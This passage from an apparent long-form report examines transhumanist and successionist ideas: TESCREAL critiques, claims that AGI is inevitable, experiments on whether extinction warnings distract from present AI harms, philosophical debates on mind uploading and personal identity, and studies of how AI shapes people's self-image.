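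The comparison also fits some believers much better than others. The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci includes in the group, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. An essay from the Social Science Research Council distinguishes "millennialism", in which a utopia arrives peacefully, from "millenarianism", in which it arrives through a catastrophe. Kurzweil fits the first description, but someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everybody fits neither, because no utopia follows.

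People can also check predictions about technology. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century and was wrong. According to the science communication group Globaia, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted the singularity for 2025, which was off by only a year if Sam Altman is right.

But religious groups have set dates too. William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, some decided that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven. The important difference is therefore how people respond when the date passes. If machines in 2035 still cannot do an ordinary office job, anyone will be able to see that Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029 has failed. Kevin Kelly's claim that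 we are already in the singularity and will recognise it only in hindsight is much harder to check, and is closer to the explanation some of Miller's followers gave.

Even a close resemblance would not show that transhumanists got their hopes from Christianity. Thomas (2024) begins *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, a story nearly four thousand years old about a king who seeks immortality. In *Virtual Immortality* (2021), Oliver Krüger finds both Christian ideas and Enlightenment ideas of progress in transhumanism, and stops short of calling it a religion.

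Geraci's best evidence of religious influence is a comparison with Japan. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. People there tended to welcome robots into this world rather than look to them for a way out of it. We would expect this if religion shapes what people hope for from machines, though Japan differs from the United States in many other ways.

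*Big bang, low bar* quotes critics who say that warnings about AI "sound closer to a religion than research". This is a weak reason to ignore the warnings, because an idea's resemblance to religion doesn't show whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe grew from a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists thought his idea looked suspiciously like Genesis. Most accepted it after 1965, when astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the hot early universe.

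Geraci argues more cautiously that these hopes influence public debate and robotics funding, whether or not they are accurate. Krüger makes a similar point about money, calling the future "an inexhaustible and very profitable resource".

### Seven ideologies and a charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres think the more important inheritance is eugenics. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they argue that seven overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after their initials, drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explains that the pair wanted one clunky term to replace a messy list of words.

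T stands for transhumanism. E is Extropianism, Max More's libertarian version of it, whose followers trusted free individuals and markets to expand intelligence without limit. S is singularitarianism, the belief that a singularity is coming. C is cosmism. Gebru and Torres mainly mean the version in the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), in which uploaded minds roam the universe and re-engineer space and time. R is Rationalism, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong in 2009 and tries to overcome biases in human reasoning. It has little to do with Descartes's rationalism. EA is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.

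The L in TESCREAL stands for longtermism, which critics and defenders define differently. Globaia describes longtermists as people who think the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, says only that they consider it one of the most important things in ethics. The stronger version depends on very large numbers of future people. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. If so, an action that raised the chance of that future by one in 10^40 would be worth 10^18 lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive.

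According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the wish to build AGI comes largely from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and eugenicist attitudes such as racism and ableism are still widespread among the people building it. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose the improvements that governments once imposed.

Critics cite Julian Huxley's eugenics and messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote one of the messages and apologised for it in 2023. A 2002 paper by Bostrom lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, among the threats to humanity's future. More recently, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ. According to Carla Cremer, a former member of the movement, someone with an average IQ of 100 would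 have lost points.

Some of this reflects very badly on the people involved, and it supports the suspicion that they ranked human beings as well as abilities. It is much weaker evidence about the people who build AI today, because messages from 1996 cannot show what engineers believe in 2026. Globaia notes that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. Bostrom pointed out in his 2002 paper that IQ scores had been rising. Eugenicists used IQ tests to sort people, but doctors later used them to show that lead was harming children, which helped to get lead out of petrol.

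Ahmed et al. (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, connect the thesis with Wynter's history of "Man". They argue that people who promise to liberate all of humanity imagine a humanity that excludes Black people and other marginalised groups. They also think that fear of an AI apocalypse has made the people who believe in it hurry to build the technology first. That fairly describes several companies, but not the people who share the fear and want nobody to build it.

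### "You can't stop us"

James O'Sullivan, who lectures on digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a political argument that doesn't depend on religion or eugenics. His *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) describes what he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Forecasters keep saying that AGI is five to 20 years away, which is close enough for companies to ask for huge investments now but too far away for anyone to hold them to the promise. Because people believe the forecast, investors and researchers move to these companies, governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind, and other kinds of AI run short of money, all of which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

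People stop asking whether anyone should build AGI and ask only who should build it first, which lets AI companies offer themselves as the responsible choice. When the companies' leaders say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us."

O'Sullivan's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's leaders cared about profit and never really about saving humanity. That may be too cynical about the employees, who could have believed that Altman was good for the mission. But the board existed to overrule commercial interests, and it failed when it tried. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can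 create $100 billion in profits, which is very different from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

Some evidence supports O'Sullivan's description of how AI executives talk. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examined 14 of their texts and found that ten both described a nearly utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. But calling technology the main driver is very different from calling it inevitable. Many historians would call steam power a main driver of nineteenth-century growth without thinking its invention was inevitable.

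*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age", in which people learn to "melt sand", turn it into chips and end up with AI. Starting with sand makes a long series of choices look like a natural process. This is a good observation, but Altman introduces the passage as "one narrow way to look at human history" and later says that the path ahead depends partly on "human will".

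O'Sullivan thinks all this affects how people see themselves. Ordinary citizens hear that AI is too complicated for them to understand and that slowing it down would be irresponsible, and he says the result is "learned helplessness". Psychologists first used the term in the 1960s for dogs that could not escape electric shocks and later failed to escape even when they could. In his view, the public is learning to be an audience for a future that other people decide. For example, a town councillor with doubts about facial recognition might vote for the contract because she believes the technology is coming anyway.

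Someone can feel helpless in this way without feeling less intelligent than a machine. The councillor feels that an engineer is more entitled to an opinion. O'Sullivan argues that this is a mistake, because people can decide whether the police should use software to predict crime without knowing how a neural network learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. He wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over such decisions, and he wants workers to have a say in how software is used to manage them.

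O'Sullivan offers no evidence that the public has learned to feel helpless, and the many people who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* seem to think they have a say. Some insiders, including Musk and the man at a large laboratory who spoke to Teslo, sound just as resigned as the public he describes. This talk may be convenient for them, but if they believe it, they are not simply deceiving the public.

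### What defenders say in reply

The most common reply to Gebru and Torres is that their label, TESCREAL, joins people who oppose each other. Brennan's example is Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone and wants an indefinite halt to the research. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. In Truthdig, Torres writes that little about AI today makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework, and counts the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause as part of it. If the same bundle of beliefs explains both why some people build these systems and why others try to stop them, we cannot use it to predict which a believer will do.

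Brennan concedes that the label refers to something real. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats argue would notice how much they agreed on, such as voting and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. These shared assumptions matter more to this report than the two men's disagreements, because they are claims about what a human being is. But Brennan is right that people can accept one of these ideas without the rest, so an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

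James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected to the TESCREAL label from the left in 2023, and compared the thesis behind it to a conspiracy theory. Thomas, who is very critical of transhumanism, accepts that it has a left-leaning wing, with Hughes as its best-known member. His own criticism, which doesn't depend on grouping transhumanism with other ideologies, is that transhumanists say too little about the economy in which companies will develop enhancements. He argues that people may therefore face pressure to conform, even if transhumanists sincerely want everyone to choose freely.

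Torres also asks what people would refuse to do if they thought they were protecting a future paradise. Brennan answers that effective altruists discuss alarming thought experiments but rarely act on them, and that the movement's large donors divide their money between present and future people. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud, is the obvious counterexample, though Brennan says the rest of the movement condemned the fraud.

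Brennan is less convincing about what the dispute is about. Brennan first says that the real disagreement is factual, because people who expect AI to cause extinction will worry about it more than about climate change, but later says that it is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. These claims contradict each other, and values probably matter more than the first one allows. Two people could agree that a project would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion and still disagree about whether to fund it before malaria nets.

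Defenders also point out that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own talk of millenarianism to theological arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century. That history doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, just as Huxley's eugenics doesn't refute transhumanism. Motives can still be a reason to discount someone's word. A chief executive who is raising money has an interest in saying that AGI is near, so it is sensible to look for evidence from other sources.

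O'Sullivan says that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. Many others who predict it want to stop them. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban until there is strong public support, which is nearly the opposite of asking people to trust visionary engineers. Even Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, wants companies to halt some of their research. O'Sullivan suggests that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, and that countries could agree to limit the most dangerous research. Many of the people he criticises would gladly support these measures. Torres also supports a moratorium.

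Finally, some of what O'Sullivan called speculative in December 2025 is now observable. AI can complete much longer tasks than it could in early 2025, as METR's results show, and AI agents have settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Critics can therefore no longer treat the forecast as only a story that companies tell investors, although none of this proves that a superintelligence will arrive or would be dangerous.

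O'Sullivan could answer that the forecast is coming true because it attracted so much money. That is probably part of the explanation, but money and confident predictions are not enough. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason, spent about $400 million, and fell well short of its goals. Even if people made this future more likely by investing in it, it could still be dangerous. Those who want to prevent it would also have some hope, since people can stop investing.

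### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

O'Sullivan and many other critics think that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. He mentions warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and people in poorer countries who look at images of abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them out.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether readers respond in this way. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

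Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how great their impact would be.

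The warnings made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who read the warnings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
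|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted *P* value accounts for the likelihood that researchers who run many tests will find some apparent effects by chance. Only the first result, an increase, meets the usual standard of a value below 0.05. Perhaps alarming stories make AI seem more powerful in general.

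The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment narrowly misses the standard, and it is what the critics would predict. It did not recur in the third experiment, which deserves more weight because it was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because the end of humanity would seem much worse than a biased hiring program. They may not have taken the existential scenarios entirely literally.

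*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the study doesn't show what years of such headlines would do. They could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas news stories compete for limited space on a front page.

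O'Sullivan's complaint is mostly about governments and funders, which the experiments did not study. He points out that the British government set up a taskforce to work on extreme risks, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, put its strictest requirements on the developers of the largest models. These are reasonable examples of where officials put their effort, but they do not show that the same officials would otherwise have helped warehouse workers. His third example, the European Union's AI Act, has a section on the risks of very capable models, but it also bans employers, with narrow exceptions, from using AI to read their workers' emotions.

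## Would an uploaded mind or an AI successor still be one of us?

Ray Kurzweil expects people to go on living as machines, and Richard Sutton thinks people could regard AIs as part of humanity and be proud of them. Kurzweil's hope depends on whether an uploaded mind would be the same person whose brain was scanned, and Sutton's depends on whether machines that were never human could still be our descendants.

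### Patterns, bodies and souls

Hans Moravec took the pattern view in *Mind Children*, holding that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, and that the rest is "mere jelly". Kurzweil defends the view by pointing to how bodies renew themselves. In a passage that the philosopher Susan Schneider quotes in Nautilus, he compares himself to "the pattern that water makes in a stream", which can last for years although the water changes every moment. He overstates the biology in saying that neurons replace all their molecules within a month, since most neurons in the cortex keep the same DNA for life. But bodies do replace most of their material while the person carries on. If the pattern is what lasts, a computer that ran the same pattern would keep the person going too.

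The pattern view is a computational version of the psychological continuity view, which goes back to John Locke. On that older view, people survive as long as their memories, intentions and character carry on in the right way, with each stage causing the next. Others think a person is a living animal, or at least its brain, and so cannot move to a computer. Still others believe that each person has an immaterial soul. On that view, survival depends on where the soul goes, which no scanner could detect.

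Philosophers are far from agreeing on what makes someone the same person over time. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", David Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers. About 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 17 per cent a biological one, and 12 per cent a "further-fact" view, on which identity involves something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. About 38 per cent called this survival and 31 per cent called it death. When Chalmers and David Bourget repeated the survey in 2020, they added a question about uploading, and just over half of respondents called it death.

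### A scan on Monday and a death on Friday

Suppose Ana, a piano teacher with a failing heart, pays a company to scan her brain on Monday. The scan doesn't harm her. By evening, a computer is running a simulation of her brain that remembers her students and believes it is Ana. She goes home, teaches on Tuesday, and dies on Friday.

On the pattern view, the upload is Ana because it has her pattern. But the woman at home has it too. If both are Ana, they must be the same person, and they plainly are not. By Tuesday night one has taught a lesson that the other knows nothing about, and on Friday only one of them dies. A defender of the pattern view could say that Ana loses only four days of memories on Friday, much as she might after a bad concussion, but the woman in the hospital bed would find that harder to believe than the upload would.

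Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to illustrate the trouble. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer him to an android body. Then he hears a doctor say he can come out of the scanner, and realises he still has the tumour. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern cannot be enough to make someone Jake. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake does this when he walks out of the laboratory, whereas the android's history would have to jump from one body to another. A company that accepted this requirement would have to tell its customers that none of them would survive as androids.

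Schneider's first point seems right, and a serious problem for Kurzweil. Her requirement of a continuous path is less certain, and it doesn't rule out every kind of uploading, although she says it does. If surgeons replaced Ana's neurons inside her skull, she would follow an unbroken path. In another Nautilus article, Schneider calls uploading "suicide" and says an upload would not be conscious, though in the book excerpt she leaves open whether machines can be conscious.

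Some philosophers try to keep the psychological view by adding that a person survives as whichever later being is their closest continuation. The woman at home is then Ana until she dies on Friday, when the upload may become the closest continuation left. It would become Ana because her heart stopped in a hospital across town, even though nothing had changed inside the computer. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on such outside facts.

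*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, from Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, questions the assumption that the original has the better claim, arguing that it conflicts with how doctors and society treat real patients. The essay instead proposes "branching psychological identity", under which Ana's life would divide on Monday and both branches would continue it. This avoids choosing between the original and the upload, but it doesn't give the woman in the hospital a reason to be less afraid.

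### Parfit's answer

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought someone in Ana's position should be less afraid. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that identity is not what matters in survival. Surgeons have removed an entire brain hemisphere from children with severe epilepsy, and the children remain the same people. So if a surgeon could move one of Ana's hemispheres to a new body and the other were destroyed, Ana would presumably survive. If the surgeon instead moved each hemisphere to a different body, both of the resulting people would be related to Ana exactly as the single survivor was. She couldn't be identical to both, since they are two people, and there would be no reason to say she is one rather than the other. Yet it would be strange to say that she had died, since either hemisphere alone would presumably have been enough for her to survive.

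Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called Relation R and which holds in both cases. It usually accompanies identity, but it can hold between one person and two later people. He also considered a teletransporter that leaves the original on Earth with a few days to live, which is almost exactly Ana's situation. He thought the original's prospects would be about as good as ordinary survival.

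Believing this changed how Parfit saw himself. He wrote that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his view. He felt closer to other people and less concerned about his own death.

Parfit's argument is strong against anyone who thinks survival must be all or nothing, but it is less convincing as advice to Ana. If a doctor tells her that Friday will be painful, she will expect to feel the pain herself, and knowing that the upload is comfortable won't help. Parfit can agree that the pain will be hers. He has to persuade her to care differently about what comes after it, and many readers who follow every step of his argument still can't do that.

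### One neuron at a time

Moravec imagined a slower procedure, and Chalmers bases his case for optimism on a similar one. Tiny machines each learn to imitate one of Ana's neurons and then take its place, until years later her brain contains no living cells. She stays awake during the replacements, goes on teaching and notices no change.

Chalmers first argues that Ana would stay conscious, assuming that the artificial parts do everything her neurons did. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which is hard to believe. If it faded, at some stage she would, for example, see only in black and white while insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that a person whose mind was working normally could be so wrong about her own experience.

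People can be very wrong about their experience, however. Patients with Anton syndrome, a rare result of brain damage, are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers could fairly answer that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Ana's would be intact. But the argument still assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which nobody has shown.

He then asks whether she would still be Ana. If the machines replace one per cent of her brain each month, it is natural to say that she survives every month up to the hundredth. Anyone who disagrees has to say which one per cent killed her. Speeding the process up from years to hours, and then to seconds, doesn't seem to make a difference in principle. If it is sped up far enough, the machines replace everything at once, which is very like scanning a brain and destroying it. So the slow case seems to show that Ana survives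 destructive uploading, which contradicts what the copying case seems to show.

Intuitions probably shift because copying leaves a rival, the woman at home, who can object. In the slow case nobody is left over, and no single step seems large enough to kill anyone. But small steps can add up, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time even though losing a single hair never makes him bald. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that a person can't survive the change without the intermediate stages. Many people make a similar distinction between a ship whose planks are replaced over the years and a replica built from scratch.

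Chalmers is fairly confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but says he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. The main views are as follows.

| View | Ana and the upload both exist | After Ana dies | Gradual replacement instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Both seem to be Ana, which is impossible | She survives but loses four days | She survives |
| Psychological continuity | The same problem, unless branching ends a person | Depends on whether a scan is the right kind of cause | She survives |
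| Closest continuation | The woman at home is Ana | The upload may become Ana | She survives |
| Living brain | The woman at home is Ana | Ana is dead | She dies, but nobody can say when |
| Soul | Presumably the woman at home is Ana | The upload is someone else, or no one | Depends on whether the soul stays |
| Parfit | Ana continues in both | Nearly everything that matters continues | Everything that matters continues |

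### What people say when psychologists ask

De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, asked Americans and others recruited online to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. When the original lived and the story described the copy from the outside, 87 per cent said only the original was them, and the rest said both were.

More surprisingly, killing the original didn't change many minds. When the scientists killed the original and the story again described the copy from outside, only 11 per cent said the copy was them, and 13 per cent said both. But when the story described waking up in the copy's body, 29 per cent chose the copy and 32 per cent chose both. The share who saw themselves in the copy rose from about a quarter to about three-fifths, although the copy and the death were the same in both versions. In a further experiment, the scientists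 brought the original back to life. Of the people who had identified with the copy, 34 per cent still did, 23 per cent switched to the original, and 41 per cent decided they were both.

De Freitas and Rips conclude that people think of a person as a single individual, and treat copies as competing to be that individual. Their results support this when one candidate has a better claim, but less so when the candidates are equal. In a story where a man named Derek steps out of two teletransporters at once, 62 per cent said both were Derek. Asked instead who could get into bed with Derek's wife, 57 per cent said both.

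De Freitas and Rips also describe an earlier study that asked about a man called Tom who received brain tissue from a dead donor. Most participants thought he was still Tom when 75 per cent of his brain tissue was the donor's, and changed their minds only at 100 per cent. So they did believe that some step was fatal, even though it was no bigger than earlier ones.

For *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and other psychologists in Helsinki ran four studies in 2018 with 952 participants, who read about a scientist replacing his neurons one by one. People who cared more about purity, or felt more sexual disgust, condemned him more. Science fiction fans and people who were anxious about death approved more. It made no important difference whether his mind ended up in a computer, an android or a chimpanzee.

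*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 1,007 people, measured approval of mind uploading on a scale from 1 to 7. Approval averaged 4.58 among people who believed that death is the end, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt that their own existence mattered also tended to approve less, but the correlation was only −0.19, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in approval, and the analysis was exploratory.

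These studies show who finds uploading repugnant or attractive, but not who thinks a person would survive it. In the story the scientist "wakes up inside the computer", so readers had to accept that he survived before they could judge him. The researchers also had his body die so that readers wouldn't worry about there being two copies of him.

### Flies and cursors

Sam Altman has acted on the pattern view. *Afterlife* (Costandi, 2026) recounts that in 2018 he paid $10,000 to join a waiting list at Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for later uploading but still doesn't offer the service. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he said.

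Scientists are a long way from being able to upload someone like Ana. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. In mice, the largest piece they had mapped in comparable detail was a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. They had also mapped a similar piece of human brain, less than a millionth of the whole, but people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how the neurons behave, and nobody had recorded the activity of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

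*The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body in March 2026. The simulated fly walked and groomed itself, but it could not form memories. A similar upload of Ana might play the piano, but it could never remember a new pupil, so on the psychological view it would hardly continue her life.

Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that in September programmers made a new map of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons, run the video game Doom. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies." He found that most such demonstrations did not run all the way from sensation to movement. The fly in the title had overlearned one song and made little use of what it saw.

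Brain implants work in people, but they do something much more modest. In November 2026 US regulators let Musk's company Neuralink begin a larger trial of an implant that more than 30 people had already received. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the implant turns signals for intended movements into computer commands. Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE, presents the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, as a possible sign that humans and machines will become one. But Arbaugh's implant moves a cursor and replaces none of his neurons, so no theory of identity gives reason to doubt that he is the same man.

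A patent Neuralink received the same month is closer to the philosophers' cases, though so far it is only a patent. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) says the patent covers neurons grown outside the body, which would then grow into the patient's brain. Even someone who thinks a person is a living animal could accept those neurons as part of the patient.

### Humanity's diary

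Most of the machines successionists have in mind would not be uploaded human minds. Schneider points out that people who think the self is an illusion might still want a superintelligent "successor", because they could value its existence without expecting to become it. Whether it would be humanity's successor or just something that came later depends on what counts as a descendant.

Being made by people is not enough to make something one of us, because people also make objects such as plastic bags. Shared values are neither necessary nor sufficient. A daughter who rejects everything her parents believe is still their daughter, and aliens who happened to agree with us about everything would be friends rather than descendants. Memory doesn't help much either, since we count the Romans as part of humanity although nobody alive remembers being one. Culture is more promising, because people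 inherit languages, recipes and proofs from strangers and pass them on.

The case for treating AI as an heir therefore rests mainly on its training. Companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models learn from our arguments, jokes and stories. An heir doesn't have to be a blood relative. Japanese business families have long adopted grown men to take over the firm, including Osamu Suzuki, who ran the Suzuki car company for decades. But these families can get to know the candidate before they hand anything over.

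One objection is that a model learns what people wrote without acquiring what made them write it. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. They call this a simulation because it matches the writer's outputs without reproducing the processes that caused them, as an emulation would. A model trained on the internet imitates humanity in much the same way. This is a good reason to deny that we would live on in it, but a weaker reason to deny that it is our heir, because children aren't emulations of their parents.

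The writing that AI models learn from is also an incomplete record of humanity. People who write a lot online, especially in English, contribute far more of it than people who don't, so an AI successor might have much in common with some people and little with the rest. Companies also train their models further for other purposes, which can make them less like the people whose writing they learned from.

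Taylor Belrose, who used to study the inner workings of AI systems, goes further in *AIs are not people* (2026) and argues that an AI can never be conscious or have moral status. Belrose's reason is that people can copy, reset and rerun an AI, whereas a living thing accumulates experiences that it cannot undo. This difference is real and would make many human practices, such as punishment and promising, hard to apply to AIs, but it doesn't show that they feel nothing. Some sedatives stop patients from remembering an operation, yet a patient who woke up during it would still have suffered. Even if a drug could erase all memory of a life, the person would still have been conscious while living it.

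Even if an AI successor began as a genuine heir to humanity, it might not remain one. Bodies and social ties help keep a person the same over time, and engineers' records do this for ordinary software. Perrier thinks a machine free to rewrite itself completely might have nothing fixed to keep it the same.

An AI trained on human writing can reasonably be called a descendant of humanity in the sense that Italian descends from Latin. The inheritance is real, but a language can survive without the people who first spoke it, so this kind of descent offers little comfort to anyone worried about human survival. People who want their successors to be "one of us" usually also want them to enjoy what they inherit and care about those who left it, which requires consciousness and good values.

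### What evidence could settle

Neuroscientists could inform Ana's decision by finding out whether a computer can reproduce what neurons do and which chemical details a model has to include. If an uploaded mouse could find its way through a maze that only the original had learned, that would be good evidence that a scan can preserve memories. Researchers could also measure whether AI systems keep the values they picked up from human writing after years of further training.

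Consciousness is harder to test. An upload built to behave like Ana would say it was conscious whether or not it was, so its claim would not settle the question. A well-supported theory of consciousness might help, but none exists yet.

Even a complete science of the brain would not settle whether Ana died on Friday, because Kurzweil and Schneider could agree about every cell and every line of code and still disagree. Philosophers have relied on thought experiments instead, but people's answers change when the same story is told from a different point of view. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes the resulting suspicion that such judgements are products of bias, and uses experiments to ask whether people who seem inconsistent are responding to something relevant. If they are, the thought experiments may still teach us something, but until we know, it would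 be rash to risk a life on them.

Chalmers predicts that once people had friends who had gone through gradual replacement and seemed unchanged, the belief that the process had killed them would come to sound slightly ridiculous. He is probably right about what people would believe, but their belief wouldn't show that their friends had survived. If the process did kill them, they could not report it, and the uploads would sincerely say that nothing had gone wrong.

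## Do these ideas change how people see themselves? The experiments and surveys

Computers were already changing what people thought about minds in the late 1970s, when the sociologist Sherry Turkle began about six years of observing and interviewing people who used them, from children with electronic toys to AI researchers at MIT. *The Second Self* (1984) describes children arguing over whether a toy that played noughts and crosses could cheat, and whether it knew it was cheating. Older children often accepted that a computer could think, but said that people were different because they had feelings. A twelve-year-old boy expected that when computers did most of the jobs, people would still taste the food and love each other.

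Turkle concluded that people were defining themselves by how they differed from computers. Philosophers had often compared people with animals, which made reason seem like what was special about humans. When people compared themselves with computers instead, feeling seemed more special. But Turkle also met programmers and students who took the computer as a model of their own minds, much as the bookkeeper came to think of memory as storage.

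Her fieldwork shows that both reactions happen, but not how common they are. Many of the people she studied spent far more time with computers than most people did in 1984, and she had no comparison group. Psychologists have since run experiments that randomly assign some people to read about AI, so any difference between the groups probably comes from the reading.

### Reading about AI

While the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people kept talking about what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how, to test this, they listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as logic, language and memory, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love. They then asked 200 people to rate both humans and AI on these attributes. Humans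 were rated higher on all 20, but by much more on the distinctive ones.

About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants. The effect kept appearing when they checked whether it came from thinking of something non-human in human terms, or from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect.

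Santoro and Monin had also expected people who had just read about clever machines to rate the shared attributes, such as logic, as less essential to being human, but these readers rated them as highly as other people did. Simmons writes that people's sense of human nature "narrowed", but it is more accurate to say that the emphasis shifted. The ratings also concern what makes someone human rather than what makes a life good, and a person can think greed is essential to human nature without being proud of it. The studies therefore support Turkle's observation, but they don't show that anyone felt better or worse about themselves.

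In an essay for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. They wonder whether people who now use these tools every day still feel threatened by them.

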